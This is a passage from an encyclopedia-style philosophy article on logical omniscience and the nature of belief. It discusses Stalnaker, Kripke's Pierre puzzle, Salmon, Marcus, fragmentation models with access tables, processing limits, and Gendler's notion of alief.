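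Suppose the traveller is only 60% sure that the second sentence excludes the same states as the first, and thinks that it might otherwise say something with a probability of just 0.2. If these doubts are independent of the doubts about the bridge, the traveller's degree of belief that the second sentence is true is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65

A traveller with a single, consistent belief state can therefore be 0.95 confident in one sentence and 0.65 confident in an equivalent one. An official who speaks only when more than 90% sure would vouch for the first sentence and stay silent about the second. The 30 cents lost on the tickets no longer looks like a contradiction, because the traveller thought the two tickets might pay out in different states.

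Stalnaker extends the idea to mathematics. On his view, every true mathematical sentence expresses the same proposition, the one that is true in all states. Nobody needs a proof to believe that proposition. People learn from a proof that a particular sentence expresses it, which is substantial information because the sentence might have meant something else.

This account keeps the simple connection between belief and action. It also correctly predicts that, in the temperature example, the doubt affects what Schwarz says about the Fahrenheit sentence but not what he wears.

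Translation is a problem for the view that mathematical information is about sentences. Suppose an English speaker and a French speaker both learn that 107 is prime. On this view, one has learned something about an English sentence and the other something about a French one, though they seem to have made the same discovery. Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, develops an objection of this kind from an argument by the logician Alonzo Church and concludes that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid it fails. The thesis *In Defence of Logical Omniscience* replies that the objection wrongly assumes that the same sentence can't be written in two languages. The reply relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between a sign, such as a string of marks, and a symbol, which is the sign together with its use. Whether it works depends on whether one can say what makes the English and French uses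 the same without appealing to the shared mathematical content that the view was supposed to explain.

Other doubts don't seem to be about words. Schwarz describes making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. A friend could have explained that the opponent can move a bishop, that Schwarz then has to do one of two things, and that either one leads to checkmate. Schwarz knew that each of these moves was legal, and no word was unclear to him.

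Schwarz gives a similar example, in which he explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 3. He says that his daughter already knew everything he told her, including what the words meant, and that the explanation only helped her connect what she knew.

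Stalnaker's second way of explaining such cases is that a mind may keep its information in separate parts. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that even together, the two ideas can't reconcile his view of propositions with the limits of ordinary thinkers.

### Finer objects of belief

Another response is to deny that the traveller's two sentences express one proposition. Gottlob Frege held that people believe thoughts, which are made up of the senses of words, and that a sense is a way of presenting what a word stands for. Bertrand Russell held that a proposition is a structure built from objects, properties and relations. The contrapositive contains two negations that the original conditional lacks, so on either view believing one can differ from believing the other. On a third view, associated with Jerry Fodor, belief is a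 relation to sentences in the mind, so the traveller may have stored a mental sentence for the conditional and none for its contrapositive.

These views easily separate logically equivalent beliefs. Richard (2013) points out in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* that they also fit some differences in behaviour. On the sets-of-states view, the belief that he threw a ball and the belief that he threw a ball if and only if 17 × 3 = 51 count as one belief, since the equation is true in every state. But the second belief involves dispositions concerning numbers and multiplication, and a creature could lack all of these while knowing all about the ball.

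Deciding how finely to divide beliefs is hard. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, mentions philosophers who argue that even "doctor" and "physician" are not always interchangeable in reports of what people believe. If every difference in wording makes a different belief, people who use different words will rarely agree about anything. If some differences in wording don't count, a person should still be able to accept one sentence and doubt another that expresses exactly the same fine-grained proposition, so the puzzle remains.

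Finer-grained propositions also let an observer describe the traveller as believing the conditional while doubting its contrapositive, but they don't explain the doubt, or why a logician accepts both sentences, or why the traveller would probably accept both after a minute of working it out on paper.

Schwarz makes a related complaint about theories that add impossible states to the possible ones so that an agent can be less than certain of a logical truth. On such a theory, when he overlooked the checkmate, he might have given some probability to a state in which his move was safe. Schwarz asks what that state would be like. Perhaps the opponent's bishop couldn't move in it, or its move was no threat. He finds none of the answers plausible, since he was never wrong about any of those things.

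### Names and the case of Pierre

Names raise a separate problem, because sentences that differ only in a name can have the same content without being logically equivalent. "Cicero was lazy" and "Tully was lazy" are about the same Roman, but neither follows logically from the other. On John Stuart Mill's view, a name's only linguistic function is to refer to its bearer, so the two sentences express the same proposition.

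Kripke describes Tom, a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to "Tully denounced Catiline" but not to "Cicero denounced Catiline". Many philosophers thought that such cases refuted Mill's view of names. They argued that if Tom believes what one sentence says but not what the other says, the sentences must say different things, and only a difference in sense between the names could explain this. Tom might, for example, think of Tully as the man who denounced Catiline and of Cicero as the author of *De Fato*.

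Kripke replies that most people don't have such descriptions. They can say only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, and they would say the same of Tully if they had heard of him. Many people know Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann only as leading physicists. They can still wonder whether the names refer to one physicist or two, and they can't find out by examining what they associate with each name.

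Kripke's main example, which Olsson (2015) retells in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, is a Frenchman called Pierre. In France, Pierre hears about the attractions of Londres and so comes to assent to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from the people around him, without a dictionary or a translation. He now assents to "London is not pretty". He hasn't changed his mind about Londres, and doesn't know that it is the city he lives in.

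Kripke derives the puzzle from a principle that people rely on whenever they report beliefs. If a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, then the speaker believes what it says. Philosophers call this the disquotational principle, because it removes the quotation marks from the speaker's sentence. It gives two results for Pierre:

- He assents to "Londres est jolie", which means that London is pretty, so he believes that London is pretty.
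- He assents to "London is not pretty", so he believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre therefore has contradictory beliefs. Yet he may be a leading logician who would reject any contradiction he noticed. He cannot discover the problem by logic alone, because he lacks a piece of geographical information.

A stronger principle adds that someone who believes something, and has no reason to keep quiet about it, will assent to a sentence that expresses it. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", so by this principle he doesn't believe that London is pretty. Now it is the observer who contradicts himself by claiming that Pierre both does and doesn't believe it.

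Kripke doesn't think the example counts specifically against Mill, because it needs only one city name and its standard translation. The puzzle can arise even without translation. In another of his examples, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a politician called Paderewski, and wrongly takes them for two men. He assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" when he is thinking of the pianist and denies it when he is thinking of the politician.

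Kripke offers no solution, but he observes that all the facts about Pierre can be stated without difficulty in one vocabulary, and that the trouble appears only in another. The first vocabulary might be a list of the states that Pierre considers possible. Each includes two cities, a pretty one that the French call "Londres" and an ugly one where he lives. The list contains no contradiction, and an observer who also knows his preferences can use it to predict what he will do. He might save up for a holiday in Londres while looking for a job that would get him out of London. An observer who recorded both as choices about London would find them baffling. The contradiction arises when the observer has to complete the sentence "Pierre believes that London is …".

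### Believing and doubting the same thing

In *Being of Two Minds*, Nathan Salmon (1995) holds that Pierre both believes and disbelieves that London is pretty, and that this involves no failure of logic. Pierre mistakes one city for two and so mistakes one proposition for two.

Salmon adds a third item to the relation between a believer and a proposition, namely the way in which the believer takes the proposition. He writes BEL(A, p, x) when a person A is disposed to agree inwardly with a proposition p, taking it in way x. He then defines two attitudes:

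- A believes p if there is some way x in which A takes p, and BEL(A, p, x).
- A withholds belief from p if there is some way x in which A takes p, and not BEL(A, p, x).

Someone can both believe and doubt a proposition, because they may believe it when they take it in one way and doubt it when they take it in another. Salmon defines doubting a proposition as disbelieving it or suspending judgement about it. Someone suspends judgement when they withhold belief from both the proposition and its negation while taking the matter in a single way.

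He extends Kripke's story by supposing that Pierre also learns Italian by listening and comes to think that "Londra" is a third city. Asked in Italian whether Londra is pretty, Pierre answers that he has no opinion. Pierre now believes that London is pretty, disbelieves it and suspends judgement about it.

Salmon gives up the rule that a rational person never believes and disbelieves the same thing. He replaces it with a weaker rule, that a rational person never does so while taking the thing in the same way. Pierre obeys the weaker rule, but someone who called London pretty and not pretty at the same time, while thinking of the city in the same way, would break it.

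Salmon shares Mill's view of names, but he argues that Frege's followers also need something like Salmon's account. The English, French and Italian sentences are ordinary translations of each other, and Pierre fully understands all three. A follower of Frege must therefore either deny that the sentences express the same thought or accept that Pierre both believes and doubts one thought. Salmon concedes that Frege himself would probably have denied that the thought is the same, on the ground that hardly anyone attaches exactly the same sense to "London" as Pierre does.

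Salmon developed the idea for other cases, but it could also apply to the logbook. As he explains in *Illogical Belief*, his propositions follow the grammatical structure of sentences quite closely, so he would presumably treat a conditional and its contrapositive as different propositions. Someone who treats propositions as sets of states could still say that the traveller takes one proposition in two ways, believing it in one and withholding belief in the other.

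Belief reports become much less informative on this account. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" means only that Pierre agrees with the proposition under at least one way of taking it. An observer can't tell from this whether he would recommend the city to a tourist, since he would do so in French but advise against it in English. To predict his behaviour, the observer must also know how he takes the proposition, and Salmon deliberately leaves open what such ways of taking it are.

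The account also implies that Tom believes Cicero denounced Catiline, which sounds wrong. Salmon answers that a report often suggests how the believer takes the proposition, but that this isn't part of the report's strict meaning. Stephen Schiffer has described a rival theory on which each report implicitly refers to a particular way of taking the proposition. Salmon thinks typical reports don't do this.

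### Marcus on assent and the impossible

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus agreed with Mill about names but rejected the step from assent to belief. In *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1990), she holds that to believe something is to be disposed, given one's desires, needs and circumstances, to act as if it were the case. On this view, sincere assent is one such act among many and doesn't automatically outweigh the rest. She also holds that beliefs are about states of affairs (arrangements of objects, properties and relations), not anything like sentences, so animals and small children can have beliefs.

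Her second claim is that nobody believes the impossible. Assent shows belief only if what the speaker assents to could be the case. London could be pretty or not pretty, so Pierre may believe each. But he doesn't believe the single claim that Londres is pretty and London isn't. Nor does he believe that Londres and London are different cities, because no city could be different from itself, though he would sincerely say that they are.

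Marcus appeals partly to intuition. If she had claimed to believe that Hesperus, the evening star, was not Phosphorus, the morning star, and then learned that both are Venus, she would say that she had been mistaken in claiming to have that belief, not that she had changed her mind. Olsson suspects that many people would say the opposite, that they used to believe it and were wrong. Richard argues that Marcus's wording creates a problem for her. Anyone who says "I was mistaken in saying that I believed it" would presumably add "I thought I believed it". But if nobody can believe an impossibility, then it is impossible that Marcus believed this one, so in thinking that she did, she believed something impossible.

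Marcus also finds support in an experiment by Donald Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith. They offered people the same pairs of options over six sessions, disguised so that nobody would remember their earlier choices. At first some people chose in circles, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. By the end everyone was almost perfectly consistent, although they had received no payoffs to learn from. Marcus suggests that these people never really believed they had the circular preferences. Olsson objects that they couldn't comment on earlier choices they didn't remember. He adds that her interpretation of the experiment depends on the intuition it was meant to support.

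Her main reason is that beliefs are supposed to guide action. Richard reconstructs the argument as a prediction about behaviour. People with Cotard's syndrome may insist that they are dead while their hearts are beating, and they behave very strangely. Someone who believed an impossibility should behave at least as strangely. Pierre behaves like anyone else, so he doesn't believe an impossibility.

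Richard answers that behaviour depends on how a believer is in touch with a thing as well as on what the believer thinks about it. In his adaptation of Aesop's fable, a dog carrying a piece of meat over a plank sees the meat's reflection in the water and takes it for a second piece. It puts down the first piece to fetch the second, planning to carry both. There is only one piece of meat, so the dog plans to leave it in one place while collecting it from another. This plan is impossible, but the dog's behaviour makes sense because it tastes the meat in its mouth and sees the meat below. The dog doesn't use sentences, so nobody could think it has an impossible belief merely because it assented to something.

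Olsson objects instead that Marcus still allows Pierre to believe that London is pretty and, separately, that it isn't. Olsson thinks this is almost as bad as believing a contradiction. He suggests strengthening her principle to require that all of a person's beliefs can be true together. But this stronger principle can't be combined with a simple test based on assent. If someone assents to "Cicero was bald" and then to "Tully was not bald", an observer who accepts each statement only when it fits the earlier ones will credit the speaker with only the first belief. If the speaker had assented in the other order, the observer would credit only the belief that Tully was not bald.

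### A mistaken sum

Pierre's error depends on a quirk of names, but an ordinary slip in arithmetic is a harder test of Marcus's claim. Suppose a carpenter repairing the footbridge has three stacks of 17 planks. She multiplies, gets 61 instead of 51, and sincerely says "Three times seventeen is sixty-one." She orders 61 brackets, one for each plank, tells her apprentice the total, and would readily bet on it. Her words and actions have the kind of coherence that Marcus looks for in a believer. But three times seventeen couldn't be 61, so Marcus has to deny that she believes it.

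Marcus could explain the carpenter's behaviour with other beliefs. If the carpenter believes that there are 61 planks on the site, that accounts for the brackets. She also believes that there are three stacks and that each has 17 planks. The three beliefs can't all be true, but each is possible on its own, and Marcus allows people to hold such beliefs. A belief that a calculator would show 61, or that the sentence "3 × 17 = 61" is true, can explain the bet.

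Kipper and colleagues offer some support for this last suggestion. Their test for acting on a proposition compares options only in the states where the proposition is true. An impossible proposition isn't true in any state, so it never gives an agent a reason to avoid anything. They propose that an agent with an impossible belief might be acting on the information that a certain sentence is true.

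The carpenter would also pay $61 for 17 bolts at $3 each, and she would expect a job of three 17-day stages to take 61 days. One mistaken belief about multiplication predicts all of this. A separate belief about planks, bolts or days could explain each act, but those beliefs wouldn't explain why the same wrong number keeps turning up. A belief about the sentence "3 × 17 = 61" would explain it, but that is Stalnaker's account again. It still has the problem with translation, because a French carpenter who made the same slip would order the same 61 brackets.

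The case is even harder for Olsson's stronger principle. The carpenter acts on three figures: the number of stacks, the size of each stack and the total. These can't all be correct, so the principle implies that at least one of them isn't something she believes.

It seems better to say that the carpenter believes that three times seventeen is 61. Marcus herself, in her last paper on the subject, presented the ban on impossible beliefs as a revision of the ordinary concept, and the carpenter's case shows how much we would lose by accepting it. Marcus's view of assent holds up better. If the carpenter had muttered "sixty-one" and then ordered 51 brackets, the order would have been better evidence than the remark of what she believed about the planks.

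Stalnaker's account doesn't fit the carpenter well either, because she knows what all the numerals mean. If asked each question separately, she would have said that three tens are 30, three sevens are 21, and 30 and 21 make 51.

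## Information available for one task and not for another

People often fail to use information they have. The carpenter who thought that three times seventeen is 61 knew all the simpler sums she needed to get 51. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut off the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to switch on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity, and would have said so if asked.

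Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare this kind of failure to searching a phone book. Finding a person's number takes seconds, but finding out whose number is 545-3899 could mean reading every page. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which had the same listings sorted by number.

In 1982, David Lewis described three beliefs he had once held: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis said that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments came into action in different situations. When he finally put them together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

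Stalnaker similarly proposed in *Inquiry* that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains what they do in one kind of situation. Each of these fragments is consistent and includes everything that follows from it, but the fragments may contradict each other. Someone can also believe "if A, then B" in one fragment and A in another without concluding that B.

Egan imagines Lewis pointing across Nassau Street to show where north was, but along the tracks when he was on the train. Egan argues against attributing a single, inconsistent belief state to him, because he never acts like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout. He acts on one sensible picture of the town in some situations and on another in the rest. Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion that it is more like an atlas, from which people select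 different maps at different times.

To predict what someone will do, an observer also needs to know which picture of the world they use for each task. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. Another witness might do the reverse. Both have the same two pictures of the culprit and are confused about the beard, but they will pick different men from a line-up.

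### Access tables

An access table lists what information an agent can use in which situations. Each row pairs a choice condition, a type of situation in which the agent has to act, with the degrees of belief the agent has in that situation. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, combine these tables with the rule that in any choice condition, the agent should maximise expected utility using the degrees of belief in the row for that condition. If the table has only one row, this is ordinary expected utility theory.

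Their main example is a word puzzle. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "-mt", though they can spell "dreamt" and would immediately agree that it ends that way. Suppose a quiz contestant is one of them. A right answer is worth 10 to her, a wrong one −5 and passing 0. Let p be her degree of belief that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. With invented numbers, two rows of her table might look like this:

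| Condition | p | Utility of answering | Utility of passing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether "dreamt" ends in "-mt" | 0.99 | 9.85 for "yes" | 0 | says "yes" |
| Asked for an English word ending in "-mt" | 0.05 | −4.25 for "dreamt" | 0 | passes |

No single value of p explains both responses. "Yes" is her best answer to the question about "dreamt" only if p is above one half, but passing on the open question is best only if p is below one third. If someone mentions "dreamt" while she is puzzling over the open question, her condition changes, and she can answer.

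The 0.05 doesn't mean that the contestant doubts whether "dreamt" is a word. Bjerring and Tang think it more natural to say she has no degree of belief about it in that condition, but a standard probability function must assign the proposition a number. Elga and Rayo deny that an observer can infer beliefs from a single row. If high confidence in one row were enough for belief, she would believe both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. If belief required high confidence in every row, she wouldn't believe that it is a word, though she clearly does. Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a set of beliefs to someone when those beliefs would predict roughly the same behaviour as the whole table.

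### The soldier in the minefield

Conditions can also differ in what the agent has to do. Elga and Rayo mention a soldier who walks an intricate path through a minefield without stepping on a mine. Suppose that he can't describe the path to a comrade, and that the safe way past a certain dead tree is to the left. Part of his table might look like this:

| Condition | Degree of belief that left is safe | What he does |
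|---|---|---|
| Walking the path | 0.999 | turns left |
| Telling a comrade the way | 0.5 | says he doesn't know |

In the row for giving directions, "left" and "right" each have an even chance of killing the comrade, so he recommends neither.

Perhaps the soldier has only a habit of moving his legs in a certain way, and no belief about the path. An observer could test this by changing what the soldier wants. If the soldier wanted to lead an enemy onto a mine and steered him to the right of the tree, he would be using his information to serve a new desire, as he should be able to do with a belief. If he had only a habit, he would probably go left again.

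Elga and Rayo also discuss a patient known as D.F., who had visual agnosia, a disorder that impairs the recognition of objects by sight. She couldn't say how a slot was tilted or turn a card to match it, but when she tried to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly at once. Ordinary skills can involve similar gaps. To turn right, competent cyclists typically start by steering left, yet most say the opposite when they explain how to turn. Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it may lie in which actions the information is available for.

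Someone may even use two rows at once. In an example Egan adapts from Stalnaker, Ron plays excellent chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. A condition therefore has to specify the kind of behaviour as well as the time and place.

### Some logic without all of it

Elga and Rayo wanted a decision theory for people who are not logically omniscient. In one of their examples, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. He should obviously look at it. But standard decision theory treats him as already certain of the answer, which implies that he would gain nothing by looking.

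Dropping the laws of probability altogether would allow too much, since Watson would still be irrational to think "It is sunny and windy" more likely than "It is sunny". It is tempting to require him to respect obvious entailments and no others, but this is impossible if he has only one set of degrees of belief. Suppose a long proof goes from A₁ to A₂, from A₂ to A₃, and so on to Aₙ, and that every step is obvious. To respect a step, Watson must be at least as confident of its conclusion as of its premise. Writing q for his degree of belief in a sentence,

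q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). He has to respect the entailment from the start of the proof to the end, however hard it was to discover.

Elga and Rayo avoid this result by spreading Watson's knowledge of logic over many rows. Like Stalnaker, they treat logical ignorance as ignorance about sentences. Each row assigns coherent probabilities to possible states, but these include odd states in which "and", "or" and "not" don't work as they actually do. Their local coherence assumption is that in each condition the agent is certain that these words work normally when applied to salient sentences, meaning the ones the agent is attending to. If A and B are salient, then:

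- P(not A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B)

Suppose Watson is attending to "It is sunny" and "It is windy and raining", but not to "It is raining" by itself. He must be at least as confident that it is windy and raining as that it is sunny, windy and raining. But he need not yet be at least as confident that it is raining as that it is windy and raining.

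Even local coherence is hard to achieve. In an example from Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player wonders whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. She assigns a probability of 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart, and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. Local coherence requires her to assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart" without pausing to work it out. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, says everybody he knows would still fail this test, and suggests measuring logical competence by degree instead.

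### Thinking as a choice

As Watson's attention shifts, he can use more logical information. Elga and Rayo imagine that one of Moriarty's associates offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. Suppose his degree of belief in it is 0.2. The bet then seems to be worth 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15 to him.

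Watson decides to think first. He attends to "S" and "not W", and becomes certain that "S and not W" is true exactly when both are. He then attends to "S and not W" together with "S", and realises that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is. Similarly, he works out that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. So the whole sentence requires it to be sunny and windy but not both. His degree of belief falls to 0, and he declines the bet.

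In the model, each step adds logical information to every row of Watson's table. The agent rules out states that conflict with the new information and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Thinking is also one of Watson's options, so his current row gives it an expected utility. Suppose that working through the sentence would settle whether it is true, and that he would pay £1 to avoid the effort. He would then bet only if the sentence were true, so his expected gain from thinking first is 0.2 × £95 − £1 = £18, compared with £15 from betting immediately. If he would pay more than £4 to avoid the effort, he should bet at once. He can choose what to think about in the same way. Thinking about a part of the sentence he hasn't considered is likely to be more useful than thinking about a part he has already worked out or about a childhood memory. But deciding whether to think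 also takes thought, and Elga and Rayo accept that their model doesn't remove this regress.

Egan thinks that adding every insight to every row is far too demanding. The rule also fits poorly with ordinary memory. In another of Egan's examples, Lucille recognises "Gretl" as the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but can't recall the name without a prompt. If watching the film had updated every row of her table, she could recall the name unprompted. Elga and Rayo call their rule a toy model and say that a more general one would probably update only some rows.

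The choice rule also doesn't test whether the agent is using the right information. Egan imagines working on his comments because he isn't thinking about his promise to pick up his children from school. Working maximises expected utility given the information he is using, but he should have had the promise in mind.

Yet it can be sensible to use some information for only some tasks. Egan argues that people who form some beliefs unreliably can limit the damage by not letting those beliefs guide most of what they do. For example, someone who becomes convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything may be better off not relying on that belief when playing billiards.

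### When any behaviour fits

Suppose a traveller crosses the footbridge on Monday, goes round on Tuesday and crosses again on Wednesday, with the same utilities each day as in the original bridge example. An observer who gives each day its own row can fit these choices perfectly by setting the traveller's degree of belief that the bridge is safe at 0.95, 0.8 and 0.95. The observer could fit any other sequence just as well with different numbers, but could not use any of them to predict what the traveller will do on Thursday.

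Egan warns that without restrictions, fragmented models may only redescribe behaviour in complicated terms, because some pairing of information and conditions will always fit what an agent does. He adds in his comments that many pairings will fit if the agent's utilities can also vary between conditions, which Elga and Rayo allow.

Elga and Rayo want the conditions to be fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They give no formula for this balance, but their example of a man called Jack suggests how it could produce predictions. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. An observer might use one row for tasks that require going from a name to an apartment and another for tasks that require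 going from an apartment to a name. The observer would then predict that Jack could deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden but couldn't call out her name at her door. If he did call out her name, the table would be wrong. An observer who added a new row for each new task could fit anything Jack did, but couldn't predict what he would do next.

Which other restrictions make sense depends on what belief is. Representationalists can require the rows to match real divisions in how the agent's mind stores information, an approach Egan attributes to Bendana and Mandelbaum. Memory experiments might then provide evidence about where the divisions are. Interpretationists can add the demand for balance to principles like those Lewis used to interpret Karl. Elga and Rayo leave open whether one table is really the agent's or some tables are just more useful than others. They don't expect rows to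 correspond to parts of the mind, because they want to be able to say that aliens with very different minds have the same information for the same task.

On any of these views, an observer who wants to make predictions has to settle the conditions before seeing the behaviour in question.

### Knowing the rules and missing the checkmate

Fragmentation can explain why someone doesn't combine information from different parts of their belief state, but not a failure within one part, because each part already includes all its logical consequences. Schwarz overlooked a checkmate although he knew the rules and could see the board, and he was presumably using all this information for one task, choosing a move. Soysal, quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, objects that playing chess doesn't make people stop knowing the rules or where the pieces are. She thinks treating every such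 failure as fragmentation is ad hoc.

Bjerring and Tang develop this into a general argument against combining fragmentation with doubts about words. Suppose that, in one part of her belief state, a logic student knows that "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the match is off" are true, knows the rule that B follows from A and "if A, then B", and understands all the sentences. In every state that this part leaves open, both sentences are true and the rule holds, so "The match is off" is true as well. The same reasoning applies to each further step of a proof, so she must already know the conclusion of any proof from these premises and rules, however long. Yet even two premises and a few rules can lead to conclusions far too complicated for a student to see immediately.

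One reply is that the student never has the premises and the rule in the same part. But then nothing ensures that she will draw even the obvious conclusion about the match, and Elga and Rayo want competent people to draw obvious conclusions. Another reply is that she knows the rule in general but doesn't recognise this case as an instance of it. Bjerring and Tang answer that people usually miss an instance because they haven't grasped the structure of the sentences, but the student has.

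Elga and Rayo can also say that the conclusion isn't salient. Their local coherence assumption covers only sentences that the agent is attending to, and they construct a model in which Watson satisfies it but still thinks that Moriarty's sentence might be true. Bjerring and Tang find it puzzling that the student could attend to two sentences and their conjunction but not to a slightly longer sentence built from the same parts. But repeating that step would produce endlessly many sentences, and she can't attend to them all.

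The student's general rule is a more serious problem. A row that made her certain that the logical words work normally in every sentence would exclude all the odd states. Elga and Rayo prove that if every row did this, the agent would be omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not". So a row that allows for ignorance of this logic can't contain the fully general rules, even though students learn them in their first year.

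Elga and Rayo could reply that knowing a rule depends on the whole table, as other beliefs do, and means generally applying the rule correctly when an instance comes to mind. Bjerring and Tang consider a similar proposal and object that it doesn't explain why the student couldn't also know the rule as a general truth.

### Limits on processing

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* defends the rival view that people miss consequences of what they know because of how their minds process representations. The paper describes a machine that is given two formulas and a limited time to turn one into the other by applying a rule. If the machine succeeds, it reports an entailment; otherwise it stops without an answer. It might have time to get from s₁ to s₂, or from s₂ to s₃, but not from s₁ to s₃. Coherent degrees of belief that respect the two shorter entailments must also respect the longer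 one, but the machine's reports don't have to come from coherent degrees of belief.

On this view, even Lewis's own example is a problem for fragmentation. The part of his belief state that guided him on Nassau Street included the beliefs that the street ran east–west and that the railroad was parallel to it. If this part also included everything that followed from those beliefs, it included the belief that the railroad ran east–west. He should then have been disposed, at least on Nassau Street, to deny that the railroad ran north–south. But he may never have been disposed to deny this. A defender could say that he would have denied it if asked on Nassau Street, and Lewis's description doesn't settle the matter. Dividing his beliefs further would avoid the problem, but would again risk having a row for every question.

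Stalnaker accepted that fragmentation doesn't explain every failure to use information. In one of his examples, a machine takes two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is even, another does the same for the second, and a third combines their results and reports only whether the sum is even. The machine as a whole can't act on whether the first number is even under any conditions, though one component registers this. A part of a fragmented belief state, by contrast, guides behaviour in at least some conditions.

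The processing view is incomplete too, as *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* acknowledges. It stipulates the limits of its machines, while an explanation of human failures would need evidence about how people reason and how much effort each step takes. It also lacks a general principle for inferring what people believe from the information they can use. And it still has to mention tasks and conditions, because a student may be able to use her knowledge of a rule to explain it but not to answer a question about a long proof. Elga and Rayo argue that it is hard to see how any account of imperfect memory could avoid this.

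The two approaches are partly compatible, since Elga and Rayo leave open what mechanism makes information available. An access table can record that Jack can recall an apartment from a name but not a name from an apartment, and a theory of memory can explain why. The approaches differ when someone uses all the relevant information and still makes a mistake. Dividing the carpenter's knowledge of arithmetic into parts might explain why she didn't get 51, but not why she got 61. An account of how she multiplies could explain both. Three sevens are 21, so she should have written down the 1 and carried the 2. If she carried 3 instead, she would have got 61.

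## When people's words and deeds disagree

The carpenter who calculated three times seventeen as 61 also ordered 61 brackets, so an observer would infer the same belief from her words as from her actions. Other people sincerely say one thing but act as if they believed another, and philosophers disagree about what such people believe.

In 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, quotes a reporter who watched a visitor clutch the side with one hand and a security guard with the other, too afraid to move towards the transparent centre. Visitors like her chose to step onto the glass and would say, if asked, that it would hold them.

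In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is clever. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

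People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (Wilkinson, 2013) discusses a patient known as Fred, who said that his wife Wilma was a double. He once urged the "double" to come with him to report Wilma's disappearance, but most of the time he was pleased to see her and treated her as if they were courting. Another patient calmly called his father's supposed impostor a nice guy and showed little concern about where his real father was.

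### Belief as considered judgement

On Gendler's account, the frightened visitor believes the walkway is safe. She would say so, bet on it and use it in her reasoning. She isn't trying to fool anyone or deceiving herself, since she readily admits the glass is safe. She also hasn't forgotten that it is safe, because then she would do far more than hesitate.

Gendler also rules out doubt, saying that nobody with the slightest doubt would willingly step onto the glass. That goes too far, since people accept small risks of death whenever they drive. But doubt is still a poor explanation of the fear, because a carpet over the glass would presumably calm most visitors without making the walkway any stronger.

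Gendler calls the source of the fear an alief. An alief links a representation of something, a feeling and a readiness to act, so they tend to occur together. On the walkway, these are the sight of a long drop, fear and an impulse to retreat. Something in the surroundings or in the person's own thoughts can set off an alief, whether or not the person notices. Unlike believing or even imagining something, having an alief doesn't involve treating anything as true.

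Experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues support this last claim. In one, people saw sugar go into two bottles, then chose which to label sugar and which to label sodium cyanide. They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide. In a follow-up, one label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant to have a drink sweetened from that bottle, though the effect was weaker. They had chosen where to put the label, so it gave them no information about the contents, and its words were true and reassuring.

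A simpler explanation is that fear and disgust are unpleasant. Someone who is certain that both bottles hold sugar may still prefer the one that doesn't make them uneasy, just as they might prefer the more comfortable of two chairs. Expected utility theory can handle this preference without a new kind of mental state, and the explanation may account for much of what Rozin found. But it can't easily explain a slip of Gendler's own. She flew to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While telling him she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in. She had nothing to gain from the search, and she was thinking at that moment about not having her wallet.

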